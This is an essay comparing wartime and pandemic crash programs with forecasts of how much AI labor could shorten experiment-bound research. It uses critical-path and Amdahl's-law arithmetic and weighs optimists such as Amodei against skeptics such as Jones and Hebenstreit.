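# What Operation Warp Speed and wartime crash programs show about speeding up physical research

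## What a crash program is and how its time is counted

A crash program is a research and production effort in which speed matters more than cost, usually in a war or other emergency. The American project that built the atomic bomb in the Second World War is the best-known case, and the COVID-19 vaccine effort of 2020 is a recent one. US regulators authorized two COVID-19 vaccines in December 2020, eleven months after Chinese researchers posted the genetic sequence of the virus. The first atomic bomb was tested in July 1945, about three and a half years after the government decided on an all-out effort. Yet cells in the vaccine laboratories still grew at their usual rate, plutonium built up in the reactors no faster than physics allowed, and volunteers in the vaccine trials fell ill only after chance exposure to the virus.

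The programs saved time mostly through the way their organizers arranged, paid for and approved the steps. For that reason, people on both sides often cite them when arguing about whether a vast supply of AI thinking would shorten research that depends on experiments, factories and patients. Answering that question requires counting a project's time carefully.

### Three programs

During World War II, the US government organized civilian science through one main agency, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD). The economists Gross and Sampat (2021), in *Crisis Innovation Policy from World War II to COVID-19*, trace it to June 1940, when an eight-member committee under the engineer Vannevar Bush began contracting military research out to universities and companies, which was radical at the time. A year later President Franklin Roosevelt created the OSRD, which absorbed the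 committee and added medical research. Yearly spending rose from $6.2 million to $167.5 million. In all, the agency spent $536 million (about $7.5 billion in 2020 dollars) on more than 2,500 contracts, though in a later essay Gross and Sampat put the number of contracts at over 2,200. Radar was the largest item. The OSRD also backed the proximity fuze, which sets off a shell as it nears its target, the mass production of penicillin, and early work on the atomic bomb.

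The Manhattan Project grew out of that early work. After the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the OSRD's uranium research became an all-out effort. The Army began building plants during 1942, and in May 1943 the OSRD handed the program over to the Army entirely. The bottleneck was fissile material (uranium-235 or plutonium), and the program pursued several production methods at once. It cost about $22 billion in 2008 dollars over five fiscal years, according to the Congressional Research Service (2009). In 1945 dollars that was about $2 billion, according to the Veterans Breakfast Club's *The Manhattan Project*, or nearly four times the OSRD's total spending.

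Operation Warp Speed was the US government's COVID-19 vaccine program. The Department of Health and Human Services and the Department of Defense announced it on May 15, 2020, with a goal of 300 million doses, the first of them by January 2021. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, reported in *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) that the departments had committed about $13 billion by the end of 2020. The program publicly backed six vaccines, and two of them, from Pfizer/BioNTech and Moderna, received emergency use authorization in December 2020. Such an authorization allows the use of an unapproved medical product in a declared emergency, on a lower standard of evidence than full approval requires. By the end of January 2021, the companies had released 63.7 million doses, about a fifth of the goal.

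The headline times depend a good deal on the start date used. The bomb took about six years counted from 1939, when Roosevelt set up a secret committee on uranium. The vaccine timeline is counted from January 2020, four months before Warp Speed existed, and Moderna had already begun its first human trial in March. The vaccine makers were also applying existing methods to a new virus. Gross and Sampat judge that earlier investment in those methods seems to have been crucial, as prewar science had been for radar and fission.

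### The critical path

In an invented example, a navy wants a new paint that keeps barnacles off its ships. Chemists choose a formula (2 months) and test it (8 months, including four spent waiting while painted panels hang in the sea). Builders put up a plant (10 months), and the plant makes the first batch (4 months). Done one after another, the steps take 24 months. The critical path is the chain of dependent steps whose total length sets a project's finishing date. In this cautious plan, all four steps are on it because each one waits for the one before.

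But the builders can start as soon as they have the formula, which takes two months. Waiting for the test result only avoids the risk of losing the money spent on building if the test fails.

| Step | Length in months | Cautious plan | Overlapped plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a formula | 2 | months 0–2 | months 0–2 |
| Test it | 8 | months 2–10 | months 2–10 |
| Build the plant | 10 | months 10–20 | months 2–12 |
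| Make the first batch | 4 | months 20–24 | months 12–16 |

Overlapping stages means starting a later stage, such as building a factory, before the earlier one has finished. Here it brings the finish forward by eight months without shortening any step. It also changes the critical path, which now runs through the formula, the plant and the batch. The test is no longer on that path and has two months to spare, so halving the testing time would not bring the finish any closer. The overlap was extreme in the bomb program. The historian James Baxter, whom Gross and Sampat quote, described "a telescoping of stages" in which the Army designed and built huge production plants before anyone had learned the lessons of the pilot plants.

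Overlapping steps requires at-risk work, which someone pays for before knowing whether the result it depends on will be favorable. If the paint fails its test in month 10, most of a plant has already been built. Two vaccine companies told GAO that the normal one-phase-at-a-time order exists partly to avoid such losses, since the later phases cost the most and each phase helps to show whether the next is likely to succeed. Warp Speed moved much of the loss onto taxpayers. According to HHS's *Fact Sheet*, steps would run simultaneously and none would be eliminated, which "increases the financial risk, but not the product risk." HHS was describing its own program, but GAO broadly agreed that the companies had kept to the usual steps, with some changes, such as running certain animal studies alongside the human trials.

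Parallel routes are different solutions to one problem that a program pursues at the same time, expecting most of them to fail. Suppose each paint formula has an even chance of passing. A navy that tries one formula at a time will on average see one failure before a success, and under the cautious plan that failure adds ten months of choosing and testing. If it tests four formulas at once, the chance that all four fail is one in sixteen, and the average delay from failures drops to under a month. The extra money spent on parallel tests reduces only this delay. The best case gets no faster, because a formula that passes on the first try would finish just as soon if tested alone.

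That calculation assumes that the formulas fail independently. Four paints with the same bad ingredient will fail together. Warp Speed's managers chose vaccines built on different technologies so that a single problem with safety, efficacy or manufacturing would be less likely to stop them all.

Combining parallel routes with overlapped stages quickly gets expensive, because it means building plants for formulas that will fail, unless the same plant can make whichever formula succeeds. HHS planned to use its vaccine factories that way where the product allowed it. The bomb program mostly could not, since a reactor for making plutonium cannot separate uranium.

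### Why anyone pays for it

Most businesses would be foolish to run the paint project like this, but the approach can make sense in a crisis. Gross and Sampat (2021), in *The Economics of Crisis Innovation Policy*, define a crisis as an immediate, extreme threat to human life, prosperity or freedom. Research in a crisis has a very large return to society, and losses mount while everyone waits for it. The standard economics of research, which goes back to Richard Nelson and Kenneth Arrow around 1960, is about whether private markets pay for enough research in normal times. Gross and Sampat (2022), in *Crisis Innovation*, write that the aim in a crisis is to limit losses. They argue for lavish spending because the harm from doing too little is far greater than the money wasted by doing too much.

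The pandemic gives a sense of how far the value of speed can exceed the money spent on it. Gross and Sampat cite an estimate by the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers that COVID-19 would cost the United States $16 trillion in economic and health losses through 2021. Spread evenly over two years, that is about $22 billion a day, while the total committed to Warp Speed by the end of 2020 was $13 billion. The comparison is crude because no vaccine ends all those losses at once, but if a vaccine removed only a tenth of them, getting it a week sooner would still prevent more than $13 billion in losses.

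The OSRD also put speed first in its routines. It favored contractors who promised the best results soonest over cheaper ones and over spreading the money more fairly. Contractors usually began work under a letter of intent, weeks or months before signing a contract. Some officials complained that Bush's committee was an end run around the established channels, and Bush later wrote, "That, in fact, is exactly what it was." Senator Harley Kilgore raised the serious objection that an agency relying on a few elite institutions would hear fewer useful ideas and so might take longer to solve its problems.

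The OSRD benefited from having a defined user, the military, which helped set priorities, reported back from the field and could order a finished device into service. The users of pandemic research in 2020 were less clearly defined and included hospitals, schools and, for vaccines, the entire population.

A crash program also tolerates waste, and the wartime work on penicillin suggests that it has to. Bush and others thought chemical synthesis was the best way to make the drug in large quantities. The synthesis effort was costly and failed during the war, while a separate program to scale up natural production succeeded. If the OSRD had backed only synthesis, soldiers would not have had penicillin.

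A crash program does little basic science. James Conant, Bush's deputy, wrote that "the basic knowledge at hand had to be turned to good account." Fission was a partial exception, since the committee first paid several universities to work out the physics. People also remember these programs because they worked, and Gross and Sampat list failed crisis programs among the questions economists have yet to study. In an earlier paper, *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (2020), they caution against generalizing too freely from the war.

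### Calendar months and hours of work

Calendar time is a poor measure of work. Ten chemists working for a year put in the same hours as 120 chemists working for a month, though a job often can't be divided that neatly. Normal projects also include long stretches in which little work gets done. One vaccine company told GAO that it might normally take six months to review the data from a mid-stage trial before starting the large final one. For COVID-19, the review took three weeks. Presumably much of the usual six months went to meetings, scheduling and caution about the cost of the next trial rather than analysis. Emergencies can also lengthen steps. At one vaccine plant, supplies that used to ship within a week took 4 to 12 weeks to arrive because of worldwide demand.

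Other months are fixed waiting time, set by a physical, biological or statistical process that more effort inside the step does not shorten. The painted panels have to hang in the sea for their four months. Hanging more panels would make the result more reliable but would not shorten the wait.

For steps that run one after another, this gives a simple formula:

total time = compressible time ÷ speed-up + fixed waiting time

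In the cautious paint plan, 20 of the 24 months are compressible and 4 are fixed. If all the compressible work goes ten times faster, the project takes 20 ÷ 10 + 4 = 6 months, which is only four times faster overall. A hundredfold speed-up brings the total to 4.2 months, and no speed-up of the compressible work can bring it below 4. (Computer scientists call the same arithmetic Amdahl's law.) Once the project is down to six months, cutting the sea test from four months to two would save two months, as much as making everything else instantaneous.

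The hard part of using the formula is deciding which months can be compressed, and by what. AI labor means the reading, designing, calculating, planning and analyzing that AI systems do for research, and excludes physical work. The overlapped plan takes 16 months. If AI labor made the choice of formula and the desk work around the test ten times faster, but did not speed up construction or production, the project would take 14.2 months, because building the plant would still take ten months and producing the batch four. If better designs and plans somehow made construction and production ten times faster too, the project would take 5 months, and the test of the panels in the sea would determine the finish date.

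Almost all of the argument about AI labor concerns the gap between those two figures. The questions are how much more or better thinking could shorten building, testing and approval, and whether it could eliminate some of the waits, for example by predicting a result well enough that nobody needs the test. The crash programs provide evidence on this, since their organizers tried to cut the same months with money, people and authority, and failed to cut some of them.

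## The case that abundant AI labor would greatly shorten physical research

The best-known case for a large speed-up is *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. He guessed that powerful AI would let biologists make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. Anthropic sells AI systems, so he has a commercial interest in the forecast, but he has also worked in biology and neuroscience and accepts much of what skeptics say about slow experiments.

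Amodei defines powerful AI as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works on its own for days or weeks, and thinks 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Its owners could run millions of copies. It would have no body, but it could order materials, operate laboratory robots and tell human technicians what to do. In biology, he describes it as a "virtual biologist" that chooses the experiments, directs whoever carries them out, and invents new ways of measuring. This is his reply to biologists who doubt the value of AI, who often say that it can analyze data but can't produce more or better data. He thinks they are picturing a tool for analysis.

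### Marginal returns to intelligence

An air force with more pilots than planes gains nothing by hiring another pilot. Economists would say the marginal return to pilots is zero until more planes arrive. Amodei wants people to think in the same way about the marginal returns to intelligence, meaning how much faster or better a task goes when more or better thinking is added and all else stays the same. He asks, "how much does being smarter help with this task, and on what timescale?"

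The answer depends on what else is in short supply. He lists five limits on what thinking can do and suggests how people and AI systems might eventually get around some of them.

| Limit | Example | Possible way around it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at a fixed rate, and many experiments have to follow one another | Learn from cells in a dish what used to require live animals |
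| Need for data | Particle physicists have many theories and too few measurements to choose between them | Build a bigger particle accelerator sooner |
| Intrinsic complexity | In a chaotic system, far more computing power extends a forecast only slightly | Little for chaos in general; in biology, tools that intervene precisely in a cell |
| Constraints from humans | The law requires clinical trials, and people are slow to change their habits | Improve the trial system, or make trials less necessary |
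| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | None |

Much of the argument depends on the last column. Amodei expects existing laboratories, methods and rules to delay powerful AI's work a lot at first, but he expects that work to change them over the years. In the formula for project time, AI labor would at first shorten only the compressible months. Later it would also reduce the fixed waiting time by replacing slow experiments with quicker ones, though he doesn't expect the waiting to disappear.

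### Why he expects a tenfold gain in biology

Amodei bases this forecast on an estimate that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, accounts for more than half of all progress in biology. His examples include genome sequencing, the gene-editing method CRISPR, and mRNA vaccines, which carry genetic instructions for making part of a virus. If he is right, the pace of progress in biology depends mostly on how often such discoveries are made, and he thinks a larger number of talented researchers could make them ten times as often.

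He offers several pieces of evidence. Very few researchers make these discoveries, and often the same people make more than one, which suggests that the discoveries depend on skill more than on luck or long searching. Many of them could also have come earlier. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it for general gene editing. The successful projects were often small and neglected, so ingenuity seems to have mattered more than money.

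This evidence is suggestive, but each piece has another possible explanation. A scientist who has made one big discovery gets more funding and better students, which would help with the next one even if skill counted for little. Some of the 25 years before CRISPR editing may have gone into experiments that better thinking could not have replaced. Amodei also cites AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, as proof that AI can beat decades of careful human modeling, though he admits that it is a narrow tool for a narrow problem.

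According to this argument, most of these discoveries don't depend on one another, so researchers could pursue many at once. Suppose that each of ten discoveries takes one team five years. A single team would need 50 years to make them all, while ten teams working at the same time would need only five, even though each discovery would still take just as long.

The same example shows why he stops at tenfold. If each discovery requires the one before it, extra teams don't help, and the work takes 50 years unless each discovery comes faster. Amodei calls this serial dependence. He adds that experiments and new equipment each take a minimum time, and that researchers have to repeat them a minimum number of times to learn what they can't deduce. Better experimental design might reduce the number of rounds, since a well-planned first round lets the second focus on the key questions. But 100 years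 of progress in one year would require too many things to go right the first time, including animal experiments and the design of expensive laboratory facilities. He is more open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years than to 100 years in one, which makes sense if parallel work has few limits and each chain of experiments has a minimum length.

A tenfold gain is hard to reach on a single project because, by the formula, fixed waiting can make up at most a tenth of the original time. For a hundredfold gain, the limit is a hundredth. In the cautious paint plan, fixed waiting made up a sixth of the original time, which is too much for either gain.

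### What he takes from the COVID-19 vaccines

Amodei's evidence about CRISPR and similar discoveries concerns basic tools. The crash programs mostly turned known science into products, which for medicines requires clinical trials. Amodei thinks bureaucracy slows trials, but he blames much of the delay on drugs that barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months and has serious side effects, so researchers need large studies to tell whether it does more good than harm. As a rule of thumb, detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many participants. If AI systems designed drugs with much larger effects, smaller trials could show that they worked.

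His example of how fast this can go is the mRNA vaccines, which he says regulators approved in 9 months and arguably should have approved in about 2. He doesn't say when the 9 months begin, but they match the time from the first human dose, in March 2020, to the emergency authorizations in December. Counting from the publication of the genetic sequence gives eleven months. Two months from the first dose would have meant authorization in May 2020, when the government was only announcing Operation Warp Speed. He doesn't break down the two months, so we have to judge his claim by what regulators learned from the data that came in later.

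His broader forecast doesn't depend on the two-month figure. He allows about a year for each drug from start to finish and assumes researchers will need a few tries. Three tries would take about three years, which fits within 5 to 10 years, and many drugs could go through the process at once.

However, a year per drug is emergency speed. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei gives 7 to 8 years as the typical time for a drug to get through the American or European regulatory process. At that pace, one attempt would take most of the decade. He still expects larger effects to shorten trials, but he now puts more weight on reform, because AI would greatly increase the number of drugs waiting for review: "Without reforms, AI will simply jam or overload this system." He wants regulators to prepare standards for accepting AI predictions in place of some tests, such as toxicity studies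 in several animal species and trials of many different doses. He says these methods may soon work, so this part of the case is also a forecast.

Even a large effect can take a long time to appear. Amodei acknowledges that the full benefit of a drug for aging might take decades to show, so he hopes for surrogate endpoints, which are early measurements that reliably predict the later outcome. Finding one would make trials much shorter, but researchers would first have to show that it predicts the outcome.

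### A century of progress in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), published by the research organization Forethought, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse go further, arguing that AI will probably produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. By their estimates, human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year. The computing power available for running AI models grows about 2.5-fold a year, and each unit of it does about ten times as much work as it did a year earlier, so the amount of AI thinking grows about 25-fold a year. Once AI systems contribute as much research effort as humans do, which they think is fairly likely within two decades, combined research effort would start to grow very quickly.

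Extra research effort has diminishing returns because discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, and because people working in parallel get in each other's way. Their model allows for both effects, and it implies that a century of progress in a decade would require total research effort to rise at least 600-fold over that decade, or nearly double every year. In their conservative scenario, once AI research effort matches human effort, it grows fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold over ten years.

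They then consider the objection that research also needs experiments, equipment and waiting. One of their replies is that total progress is an average, so mathematics, computer science and fields that rely on simulation could advance quickly enough to give the world its century of progress even if medicine stood still. That may be true, but it doesn't show that physical research would speed up, and they themselves expect smaller gains there if experiments are slow or expensive.

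Their more relevant reply is that abundant thinking would make each experiment much more useful. If laboratory time were the scarce resource, it would be worth spending the equivalent of millions of years of human research on designing the best experiments and analyzing the results. AI systems could also reexamine old data and replace some physical tests with simulations. People could move from desk work to running experiments, and robots could take over later.

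To allow for physical obstacles, MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the required growth in research effort from roughly 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold, which is still far below ten million. This extra factor of ten is weak because they assume it rather than derive it from how long experiments take. It also implies that enough thinking can always make up for a shortage of experiments, but thinking can't make up for fixed waiting time unless someone can predict the result.

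### Faster building as well as faster thinking

More laboratories and factories would relieve part of the shortage. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), a self-described rough research note, outlines how AI might produce them. At first, AI systems would direct human workers, using cameras and microphones to give each person advice in real time. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that physical output would double as workers became more productive, triple as firms were better run, and double again as people left desk jobs for physical work. Together, these changes would raise output about tenfold.

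After that, robots would build factories that make more robots. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the pace from US manufacturing, whose yearly output is worth about half as much as its buildings and equipment. If all of that output went into new buildings and equipment, the stock would double in about two years. They think better management by AI could bring this down to a year or less, though in an appendix they settle on "a few years" for the first doublings in practice. They suggest that much later, robots might double in number in days or weeks. They base this on how fast fruit flies and rats breed, which is evidence that such speeds are physically possible but not that engineers could reach them soon. Davidson and MacAskill returned to the case for doubling every week in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a Forethought podcast from January 2026.

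This view goes further than Amodei's. He thinks AI systems will help to build better ones, but that the gains will shrink as other limits take over. Davidson and Hadshar accept that physical production will speed up later and more slowly than AI. They also say that some technologies may not advance faster until the industrial expansion has begun, because researchers will lack the facilities for experiments. For those technologies, faster progress would depend on how quickly the facilities could be built. New laboratories would then let researchers run more experiments at once, but wouldn't make each experiment faster.

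### What would have to be true of the crash programs

Supporters of this view make little use of the wartime record. MacAskill and Moorhouse do imagine the Manhattan Project happening ten times faster, with three months between its launch and the bombing of Hiroshima, to show how little time leaders would have to make decisions. But they speed up every event equally, so the exercise can't show whether AI labor would have made plutonium any sooner.

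If AI labor could make projects like these ten times faster, there should be many months in their histories that better thinking could have saved. For example, where programs pursued several routes at once, good enough predictions would have let organizers skip the ones that failed. This would have saved time only where the failed routes delayed the successful one or took workers and materials from it. Adding able scientists should also have brought results sooner, even in programs that spent most of their time building. Construction schedules should have depended heavily on design and planning, and less on the number of workers or the supply of materials.

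If the optimists are right, the remaining waits should have been short compared with the whole project, or someone should have found a way to avoid them. For the vaccines, the two-month claim is also true only if the later trial data added little that regulators needed. The bomb may be the hardest case for the optimists, since the government had already put speed ahead of cost and the work still took about three and a half years. For a tenfold gain, AI labor would have had to cut that to about four months, including the time to build the plants and produce the fissile material.

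## The case that experiments, construction and waiting set the pace

Skeptics think the same programs were fast because they had money, buildings and authority. In the hypothetical paint plan, the navy saved eight months by paying for a plant before the test was over, which required no extra thinking about the paint itself.

An AI system could have advised the people who ran these programs, but its advice would not have supplied the steel, the money or the legal power to act. If thinking took up only a small part of the schedule, faster thinking would mostly have meant that people started waiting sooner for a plant, a shipment or a test result.

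### How much of a project is thinking

Duraisamy studies turbulence, a field that depends on both computation and measurement. His *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (2025) sorts what slows research into five groups: insight, routine work such as cleaning data, experiments, equipment and capital, and verification, which includes safety certification. He expects AI to speed up mainly the first two. By Amdahl's law, if AI can speed up only the work that takes a share f of a project's time, the whole project can go at most 1 ÷ (1 − f) times as fast.

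Duraisamy guesses that AI can speed up about 90 percent of the work in pure mathematics, which would allow at most a tenfold gain. In commercial aviation he puts the share at perhaps 30 percent, which limits the gain to about 1.4 times, because engineers have to build prototypes, test them for thousands of hours and convince regulators. He admits that these shares are rough and could change if better thinking produced new tools for the physical work.

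Mathematics has since moved quickly. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts after giving one of its models about 4,000 open problems (DeBardeleben, *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, 2026). Some of the proofs may still contain errors. DeBardeleben, who works at Los Alamos National Laboratory, thinks reviewing and correcting the results has become the slow part even in mathematics, where checking an answer doesn't require building anything.

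Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* lists some of the usual delays in biomedicine: 12 to 18 months for a grant, years to recruit patients, and many months to breed mice with the right genes. If reading the literature and forming hypotheses take up 5 percent of a project, doing both 100 times faster saves less than 5 percent of the time.

Blekhman's best example is Capable, a company that says it can go from an AI-led drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. To do this, it built its own animal facility, got its protocols approved in advance and kept veterinarians on standby. Like a crash program, the company pays for capacity and gets approval before it knows which drug it will test. Blekhman credits the speed entirely to the laboratory, which goes a little too far, because a team that spent weeks designing each drug would also have missed the 24-hour mark.

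Many of the delays on Blekhman's list could also be shortened. A grant application spends most of its 12 to 18 months in a queue, and he wants funders to decide within four weeks. He thinks institutions would have to change their own procedures to make that possible, whatever AI can do.

### A three-year project in biomedicine

Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues worked out the same argument in more detail in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025). They divided a biomedical project into nine tasks: reviewing what is known, forming hypotheses, designing experiments, getting ethics approval and permits, carrying out the experiments, analyzing the data, interpreting the results, writing the paper, and getting it published. They classified only carrying out the experiments as physical work and the other eight tasks as cognitive.

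They then searched five years of literature for reports of how much AI and laboratory automation had sped up such tasks, and found 20 figures in 16 publications. One AI system wrote encyclopedia-style articles in 8 minutes, while human editors report taking 10 to 40 hours. A robot chemist carried out 688 experiments in 8 days, while a person would have needed an estimated half a day for each. It did this by handling 16 samples at a time and working around the clock, which increased output but did not necessarily make any single reaction finish sooner.

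Most of the speed-up figures were either below threefold or far higher. Hebenstreit and colleagues chose twofold from the low group as realistic for current AI. From the high group, they chose 100-fold for cognitive tasks and 25-fold for physical ones as a maximum for future AI systems that also control capable robots. They applied these figures to a hypothetical 36-month project, about the length of a doctorate, using the same formula as for the paint plan. They kept three of those months fixed for processes such as cell growth.

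| Speed-up | Cognitive work (months) | Physical work (months) | Fixed waiting (months) | Total (months) | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 9 | 3 | 36 | none |
| Both kinds of work 2 times faster | 12 | 4.5 | 3 | 19.5 | 1.8 times |
| Physical work alone 25 times faster | 24 | 0.4 | 3 | 27.4 | 1.3 times |
| Cognitive work alone 100 times faster | 0.2 | 9 | 3 | 12.2 | 3 times |
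| Both at their maximum | 0.2 | 0.4 | 3 | 3.6 | 10 times |

If only the thinking speeds up, the project takes 12.2 months, and laboratory work and waiting account for 12 of them. Making the thinking instantaneous would save only about another week. If the physical work speeds up as well, the waiting still takes three months, but its share rises from 8 percent of the original project to 83 percent of the shortened one.

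The same table also supports the optimists' case. Faster thinking alone makes the project three times as fast, a much larger gain than faster physical work provides, and the two together give the tenfold gain that Amodei guessed for biology. Few people would say that AI had failed to speed up science if every three-year project in medicine took one year.

The threefold gain depends partly on how much of the project is cognitive work. In the imaginary project the share is two-thirds, which may be typical of a doctorate but seems unlikely for a crash program that has to build factories. If the proportions were reversed, with 12 months of cognitive work and 24 of physical work and waiting, thinking 100 times faster would cut the total from 36 months to about 24, a gain of only 1.5 times.

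The 24 cognitive months also include ethics approval and publication, which consist largely of waiting for other people. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite a study in which peer review took 17 weeks, although reviewers typically spend about six hours on each round. If 6 of the 24 months were queues that AI could not shorten, the project would take about 18 months, a twofold speedup. A crash program could probably skip many of these queues, because its organizers have the authority to bypass them and don't have to wait for a journal to accept their results.

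Hebenstreit and colleagues also consulted eight senior biomedical researchers, each of whom had led a study published in a leading journal. Their projects had taken 72 months on average, twice as long as the imaginary project, with 73 percent of the time going to cognitive tasks. Most thought the maximum speed-ups were too high for the central parts of research. All seven who answered said so about designing experiments, and seven of the eight said so about carrying them out and about forming hypotheses. One pointed out that "the blood sampling of 200 individuals" takes a definite time. The researchers were more open to large gains in paperwork, and half found a hundredfold speed-up plausible for writing papers.

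Eight people are too few to settle anything, and they were giving opinions about systems that don't exist yet. Their doubts are still interesting because two of the tasks, designing experiments and forming hypotheses, are mental work. On those tasks they disagree with the optimists about how good AI will be, not about whether cells grow at a fixed rate.

The literature behind the speed-ups is thin too. Some of the figures come from companies describing their own products, and researchers are more likely to publish successes than failures. The study also assumes that scientists keep doing the same experiments. Hebenstreit and colleagues deliberately left out simulations that might replace some of them, though they say such simulations could shorten the remaining wait. Amodei, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect much of the gain they predict to come from replacing experiments this way, so the three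 fixed months aren't evidence against their view.

### Why extra thinking soon runs short of other things

The same argument applies to money. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Jones (2025) uses an economic model to try to measure what Amodei calls the "marginal returns to intelligence". In the model, a research group divides a fixed budget between tasks that people do and tasks that machines do. Every task is necessary, and the group's output is a harmonic mean, a kind of average in which the weakest tasks count most. If there are two equally important tasks, making one of them infinitely productive only doubles the output. The model's elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another, is 0.5, a low value.

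Suppose machine tasks take up a third of the budget, roughly the share of American research spending that doesn't go to labor, and machines become infinitely good at them. Those tasks no longer limit progress, which becomes 1.5 times as fast. Researchers can then spend the money they save on the human tasks, which speeds up progress by another factor of 1.5, making it 2.25 times as fast in all. If AI can do only half of the machine tasks, and the rest require equipment like microscopes and particle accelerators, progress becomes 1.44 times as fast.

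These figures are low partly because they are for a case in which people keep all their current tasks. The AI that Amodei describes would take over most of the desk work, and Jones considers that case too. Assuming that people start out doing half of all research tasks, he finds that a tenfold gain becomes possible once AI takes over about half of theirs. To reach that gain, machines must also become about 100 times as productive if AI takes over 60 percent of people's tasks, or about ten times as productive if it takes over 80 percent. The number of tasks that AI can do therefore matters more than how well it does them. Jones expects enormous gains in software and mathematics but perhaps modest ones in drug development and particle physics, where experiments make up a large share of the work.

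Jones takes his value for the elasticity from an earlier study of hundreds of scientific and technical fields, but that study compared teams with different people, so it is only indirect evidence about machines. His model also assumes a fixed budget, while a crash program spends whatever it takes to get more of the scarce inputs. In the model, doubling the budget doubles the rate of progress. In practice, fixed waiting times also limit how much money can speed up the work, and the model doesn't include them.

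MacAskill and Moorhouse would reply that better thinking makes each experiment more useful. DeBardeleben agrees that a well-tested simulation can rule out many candidates before anyone takes them to a laboratory. But he argues that a model can't use a measurement nobody has made, and that simulations themselves depend on earlier measurements. AlphaFold, one of Amodei's main examples, relied on data that Duraisamy estimates probably took about 100,000 years of doctoral work to produce. Once those data existed, the predictions were very fast. A new virus or an untried reactor may have no comparable data for AI to learn from.

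### Limits that people choose

Some tests are slow because people won't accept the risk of doing them faster. Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) by comparing self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Both improved through trial and error. AlphaZero needed a few hours, because it could play huge numbers of games without hurting anyone. Self-driving cars took more than two decades, because developers could not safely put many more cars on the road after each round of improvement.

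Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same limit wherever new knowledge requires experiments on people, from drug testing to economic policy. They think societies probably won't allow a rapid increase in such experiments, and shouldn't. A government can relax this limit, unlike the growth rate of a cell, for example through emergency use authorizations. But relaxing it means accepting more risk. Extra thinking helps only if it makes the tests safer or gives regulators a good reason to require less testing.

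Another argument is that new technology spreads slowly. Factories took decades to benefit much from electricity because their owners had to redesign the buildings and reorganize the work. This argument applies less to crash programs, which usually have a customer waiting for the product.

### Where the two views part

The two sides largely agree on the arithmetic. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, even finds Amodei's forecast consistent with Amdahl's law. They disagree about the inputs to the formula, and the history of the crash programs bears on that disagreement in six ways.

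- What the programs really shortened. If most of the savings came from starting plants and trials early, AI labor could have added little to them. Savings from faster analysis and planning would favor the optimists.
- Which waits are fixed. A delay may come from physics or biology, or from a queue, a shortage or a rule that somebody could have changed.
- What added experts brought. Wartime programs recruited thousands of scientists and engineers, which is about as close as history comes to a sudden supply of extra thinking.
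- Whether prediction can replace trials. Good enough predictions would have spared the programs some tests, and perhaps some of the plants they built as insurance.
- Whether the famous successes are a fair sample. Other programs had money, talent and political support and still ran late or failed, and they may say more about what those things can't buy.
- What haste costs. Skipping a wait saves less than it seems to if people get hurt or the work has to be done again.

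## How the Manhattan Project bought time with duplicate plants

In February 1945, the scientists at Los Alamos, the project's bomb laboratory in New Mexico, settled the design of the uranium bomb and were confident enough to skip testing it. The bomb wasn't ready until about the beginning of August, because the plants in Tennessee needed those months to make enough uranium-235. For most of the project, progress at plants like these, rather than on the theory of the bomb, determined how soon a bomb could be ready.

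### Five ways to make the material

In December 1938, the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered in Berlin that uranium atoms split when neutrons hit them. By March 1940, American physicists had shown that slow neutrons split uranium-235, which makes up only about one atom in 140 of natural uranium. Almost all the rest is uranium-238, which is slightly heavier but chemically identical, so ordinary chemical methods can't separate the two. Physicists already had a laboratory instrument that could, but one such instrument would have needed 27,000 years to collect one gram, according to *The Manhattan Project* (2010) by F. G. Gosling, the Department of Energy's chief historian.

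A second possibility appeared in early 1941, when the chemist Glenn Seaborg and his colleagues in California identified plutonium. Plutonium forms when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons, as happens in a reactor. It also splits, and because it is a different element, chemists can extract it from the uranium.

By 1942 there were several ways to produce one material or the other, and the experts kept changing their minds about which was best.

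| Route | What experts thought of it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Centrifuge | Many scientists' favorite in 1940 | The project dropped it in November 1942, after test machines kept breaking |
| Gaseous diffusion | The only method a British committee recommended in 1941; the British had given up on it by mid-1944 | The K-25 plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, began to work properly around March 1945 |
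| Electromagnetic separation | The British committee dismissed it; it was the leader by fall 1942; a review that December doubted it could make enough | The Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge started months late but did the final enrichment in 1945 |
| Thermal diffusion | A government committee rejected it in 1940 | The Army added a plant at Oak Ridge in 1944 |
| Plutonium from reactors | The British committee dismissed it; in 1942 the chemical company DuPont thought success by 1945 unlikely | Reactors at Hanford, Washington, made the plutonium for the first test |

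On May 23, 1942, the leaders of the research considered every method in the table except thermal diffusion, which the Navy was developing separately. They couldn't pick the best of the four, so they recommended moving all of them toward full production. In an interview published by Voices of the Manhattan Project, a questioner puts the number of feasible methods that spring at about five. Through the summer, Conant refused to abandon any method. According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation, he did so despite pleas from his own committee and disbelief in the Army at the resources required.

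His position makes sense if nobody could have known in advance what would go wrong. Lenfle explains in *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* that managers in that situation can either learn by trial and error or develop several solutions at once.

### The arithmetic of parallel routes

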